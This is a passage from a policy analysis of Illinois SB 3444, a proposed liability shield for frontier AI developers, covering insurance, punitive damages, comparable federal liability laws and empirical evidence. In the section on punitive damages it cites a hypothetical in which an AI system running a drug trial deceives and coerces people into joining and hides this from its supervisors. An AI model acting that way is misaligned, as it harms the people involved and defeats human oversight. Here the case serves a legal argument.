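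This is a good argument for limiting liability somewhere, but not for starting at SB 3444's thresholds. If each death led to a $5 million claim, 100 deaths would cost $500 million, a fortieth of Trout's $20 billion ceiling. The $1 billion property threshold is a twentieth of it. A legislature worried about uninsurable losses could cap a developer's liability at $20 billion. SB 3444 would instead have removed all liability for negligence for harms that met its thresholds, including the part that insurers could cover.

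Uncertainty is also a weaker objection than it seems, because insurers can cover poorly understood risks by charging more. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that they covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. A shield would make an insurance market less likely to develop, because a company has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can win. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance probably won't work in AI policy without liability.

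Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for AI companies could raise insurance costs enough to hurt the people it aims to protect. This risk is a reason for legislators to be careful about adding strict liability, but SB 3444 would have removed negligence claims as well.

### Blaming a toolmaker for a stranger's crime

Many people would think it unfair to make a developer pay for a massacre that a terrorist planned and carried out. The terrorist is far more to blame, and millions of other people use the same model harmlessly. Congress accepted a version of this argument for guns in 2005, when it protected manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. That law also requires little in return, though it still allows lawsuits against sellers who knowingly break gun laws or supply a gun to someone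 they should know is dangerous.

Ordinary Illinois law already gives toolmakers a lot of protection, because victims must prove duty, foreseeability and causation. A developer that could not have foreseen an attack, or could not reasonably have prevented it, should win a negligence case without the shield. The shield would matter most when the developer could have foreseen and prevented the attack but carelessly failed to. It would also cover autonomous crimes by AI agents, where there may be no human criminal to blame.

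A second reply is that AI developers can usually prevent harm at lower cost than users or operators. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars on this point, with many caveats. Victims have even less control. Weil argues that dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor, but strangers harmed by an AI system have no such influence over the company.

Some harms are outside a developer's control. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI companies may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a foreign government, and suggests direct government help with security.

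### Delayed models and less candid reports

Fear of lawsuits could also delay useful products. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI legal tools, warns that relying on liability alone can make companies too cautious when a technology is new and its risks are uncertain.

The strongest version of this argument is that developers pay for the harm they cause but don't collect all the benefits they create. Suppose a model would create $5 billion of benefits by speeding up medical research, of which the developer would earn $1 billion. If the model would also cause $2 billion of expected harm, a fully liable developer wouldn't release it, even though society would gain $3 billion overall.

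Weil proposes rewarding the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A shield is a poorly targeted subsidy because its value to a developer grows with the danger of its model. The developer of a safe model for medical research would gain almost nothing from it. But the proposal depends on a government paying those rewards and choosing the right projects.

Liability might make safety reports less candid. If a developer publishes a test showing that its model can help someone make a nerve agent, victims of a later attack can use the report to show that the danger was foreseeable. The company's lawyers might therefore want a vaguer report, and a shield could reduce that incentive.

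SB 3444's shield would have given developers a reason not to look for dangers, because it kept liability for recklessness, which depends on what the company knew. A developer that found a serious danger and released the model anyway could have lost the shield, while one that never ran the test would probably have kept it. Under negligence law, a company can be held liable for failing to run an obvious test. The bill would have made avoiding such tests easier by letting developers choose which ones to put in their protocols.

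Legislators who want candid reports could bar the use of those reports in lawsuits for damages instead of shielding the companies from liability. Federal law already bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in such lawsuits.

### What a precaution is worth

Liability affects safety by changing which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose a $20 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected loss by $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion), so society would gain $30 million on average if the developer took it.

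A developer liable for the whole disaster would take the precaution, because it would save more in expected damages than it spent. The shield would remove that saving. A shielded developer might still take the precaution to protect its reputation, satisfy a regulator or prevent deaths, but liability would give it no reason to unless skipping the precaution would be reckless.

Most real developers are somewhere in between, because victims often lose in court. If victims of this disaster had a 30% chance of winning, the precaution would save the developer only $15 million in expected damages, less than it costs. Liability alone would justify the spending only if that chance were above 40%.

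| Developer's position | Expected payment if the disaster happens | Saving from the precaution | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be liable, and can pay in full | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| 30% chance of being liable, and can pay in full | $3 billion | $15 million | No |
| Certain to be liable, but can pay only $2 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| Shielded, and not reckless | Nothing | Nothing | No |

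The case against SB 3444 is a little weaker if Illinois courts would rarely hold developers liable for catastrophes, because the shield would then remove an incentive that was already too small. Nobody knows how often victims would win, because no court has decided such a case.

Unlike a list of required precautions, liability can reward a company for precautions that no legislator or regulator has thought of. A developer that invents a better way to detect weapons research benefits from the disasters it prevents, even if no rule mentions the method. Weil argues that a shield replaces this broad incentive with "a narrow incentive to do only what earns the shield." Under SB 3444, a developer would earn the shield by publishing the documents and following the protocol until release.

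However, negligence law provides only part of this advantage. In Weil's example, when a driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether a developer used well-established safety practices. A developer could then meet the standard without inventing anything. Strict liability would reward new precautions much more reliably, but it is unclear whether Illinois courts would apply it to an AI model. The shield would therefore discourage less safety innovation than a comparison with strict liability suggests.

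### When the company can't pay

The third row of the table shows the "judgment-proof" problem, in which a company doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. Such a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. In this example, the $20 million precaution pays for itself only if the developer has at least $4 billion at stake.

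The problem affects startups more than large companies. Trout asked whether AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought many startups would go bankrupt, but was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money.

Trout used figures from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion. By May 2026, according to Transformer, it was about to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation. A company that can raise that much could probably pay for a $10 billion disaster, although a valuation isn't cash and investors might pull out after a disaster.

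In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI-enabled pandemic could cost as much, which no company could pay. The shield would change little in those cases, because once damages would bankrupt a company, larger damages would not deter it further. The shield would weaken incentives more for disasters costing perhaps $1 billion to $20 billion, which the largest developers could pay for and might spend money to prevent without it.

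Trout doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. Trout thinks leaders like Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, because they believe they are in a race with enormous stakes. If that is right, the table exaggerates how much liability affects developers, and direct safety rules matter more. But it would be odd to respond to that race by reducing what companies pay for accidents.

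### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could deal with the judgment-proof problem by requiring developers to buy insurance. If the developer that can pay only $2 billion had to insure the other $8 billion, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected loss by 0.005 x $8 billion, or $40 million. If the insurer lowered the premium by that amount, the developer would save $40 million on insurance and another $10 million on its own expected losses, so it would spend the $20 million on the precaution.

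This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Otherwise insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company with coverage has less to lose from one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting customers, refusing risky ones and making the rest pay part of each loss. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives an example from construction, where insurers encourage local governments to adopt building codes by grading how rigorously each community enforces them and setting prices accordingly.

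Weil and Trout both favor an insurance requirement but disagree on the details. Weil wants insurers to replace the auditors that developers would hire under some current proposals, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a danger. Trout prefers a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, with one specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so his proposal could benefit his employer's industry.

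Weil acknowledges that insurers couldn't pay the full damages from an extreme catastrophe either, so their premiums won't reflect that risk. One response is to make all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a disaster, which would also give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, in which investors put money into a fund and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and their combined payments equaled 10% to 14% of the fund, it could hold about $350 million to $500 million. That would be at most half of the smallest property loss that counts as a critical harm under SB 3444, though Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

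### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also proposes making developers pay for disasters that almost happened. Since no company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, courts would make developers pay damages for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug then makes 100 participants very ill, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

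SB 3444 could have blocked this case. If the system was a frontier model and all 100 participants suffered serious injury, the event would meet the bill's threshold. The AI also acted without meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would probably be a crime if a human did the same. A qualifying developer that was not reckless would owe neither the $2 billion nor the original $10 million.

Punitive damages of this kind would face serious obstacles even without a shield. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges. Weil's award would also be 200 times the compensatory damages, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten times or more will rarely be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards would give developers a noisy signal about which risks to reduce. It proposes that the government insure the largest risks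 and charge each developer according to how dangerous its work is.

Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk has to estimate that risk, and that a jury would at least know how one system had failed. That is fair, but a government insurer could spread its estimate over many companies and revise it every year, while one jury's error could cost a developer billions. Weil concedes that the approach fails if no smaller accidents come before a catastrophe.

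### What other liability limits ask for in return

If a developer doesn't pay for a disaster, the loss falls on the victims, their insurers and taxpayers. Tort law doesn't compensate victims dependably, since cases take years and victims may lose. But SB 3444 would have made recovery much less likely without providing another source of compensation. Other laws that limit liability show what a legislature can demand in exchange.

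The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. In the most serious accidents, operators must give up defenses based on fault, so victims don't have to prove negligence. A reactor also needs a federal license to operate.

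The PREP Act of 2005 protects the makers and distributors of vaccines, drugs and devices that the government needs in a health emergency. The protection begins only when the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration, and the products generally need federal approval or emergency authorization. The shield is stronger than SB 3444's because victims must prove willful misconduct, not just recklessness. In return, a federal fund pays for serious injuries and deaths, but it has been a poor substitute for lawsuits. Claimants usually have only one year to apply, and by 2025 the fund had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products and paid fewer than 100.

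The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers anti-terrorism technology, such as bomb detectors. A seller must apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews whether the product works and how much insurance the seller needs. The law then limits the seller's liability for a terrorist attack to the amount of that insurance. Sellers can apply for a further certification that gives them a defense against most claims, unless they deceived the department. The law is especially relevant to SB 3444 because both deal with harm from an attacker's crime, but the SAFETY Act requires both a government review and insurance.

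The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, is the bill most similar to SB 3444. It would protect AI developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product and an error harms a client. Developers would have to publish technical documentation and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, and keep both up to date. Like SB 3444, the bill requires disclosure and doesn't protect reckless developers. But the client could still sue the doctor or lawyer, who often has malpractice insurance. If SB 3444 shielded the developer, someone injured in a nerve agent attack would usually have only the attackers to sue.

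| Law | Compensation fund | Compulsory insurance | Prior approval | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Yes, from reactor operators | Yes | Yes | Through licensing |
| PREP Act | Yes, from the government | No | Usually | Through product approval |
| SAFETY Act | No | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| RISE Act (proposed) | No | No | No | Yes |
| SB 3444 (not enacted) | No | No | No | Yes, for developers using the publication route |

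The text of SB 3444 has no counterpart to the first three columns. Even under the federal testing route, the agency doesn't have to approve a developer's models. This supports Weil's description, in Munis, of the bill as "pretty indefensible," and Charlie Bullock's similarly harsh verdict. Weil has long campaigned for stricter AI liability, but people who don't share that view can still find the exchange lopsided, because the nuclear industry gives the public far more in return for its limited liability.

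A version of the nuclear bargain might suit AI better. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and requiring them to carry insurance. Victims wouldn't need to prove fault, and developers would know the most they could owe.

Weil objects to the limit because nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, and wants developers or their insurers to bear as much of the risk as possible. Regulators do know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control the risk that its operator doesn't pay for. The disagreement is partly about whether liability is meant mainly to compensate victims or to prevent harm. A cap with a guaranteed fund is attractive for compensating victims, but it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

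Some states have considered requiring more of AI companies than SB 3444 did. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met standards set by an accredited private organization. That bill failed, and Weil criticized it because developers could choose a lenient certifier. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program in which certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it.

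### Evidence on liability and safety

No study has measured how a liability shield affects frontier AI developers, so the evidence comes from other industries. That evidence moderately supports the theory that companies take less care when they don't expect to pay damages.

The best evidence concerns companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state made them post bonds against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, and they tended to be small firms with poor environmental records. Well blowouts and water contamination then fell sharply. This suggests that making companies financially responsible can improve safety, partly by driving out the most dangerous ones. But Texas changed producers' ability to pay for damage, while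 SB 3444 would have changed the rules on when developers are liable for it.

Studies of medical malpractice are closer to the bill in that respect, and they conflict. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that patient safety in hospitals gradually got worse in five states that capped damages. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found that active-duty patients at US military hospitals, who can't sue, received about 5% less intensive inpatient care than patients who could, with no measurable harm to their health. The second result supports the worry that liability can lead to wasteful caution. But even without liability, hospitals have more reasons to keep their own patients healthy than an AI developer has to protect strangers.

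Evidence on product liability is also mixed. Trout's review finds that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, because customers already avoid dangerous products. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderate liability costs encouraged companies to develop new products, while very high costs discouraged them.

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that this made accidents less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. That explanation wouldn't apply to a nerve agent attack on a train station, where the victims never chose to use the model and can do almost nothing to make it safer.
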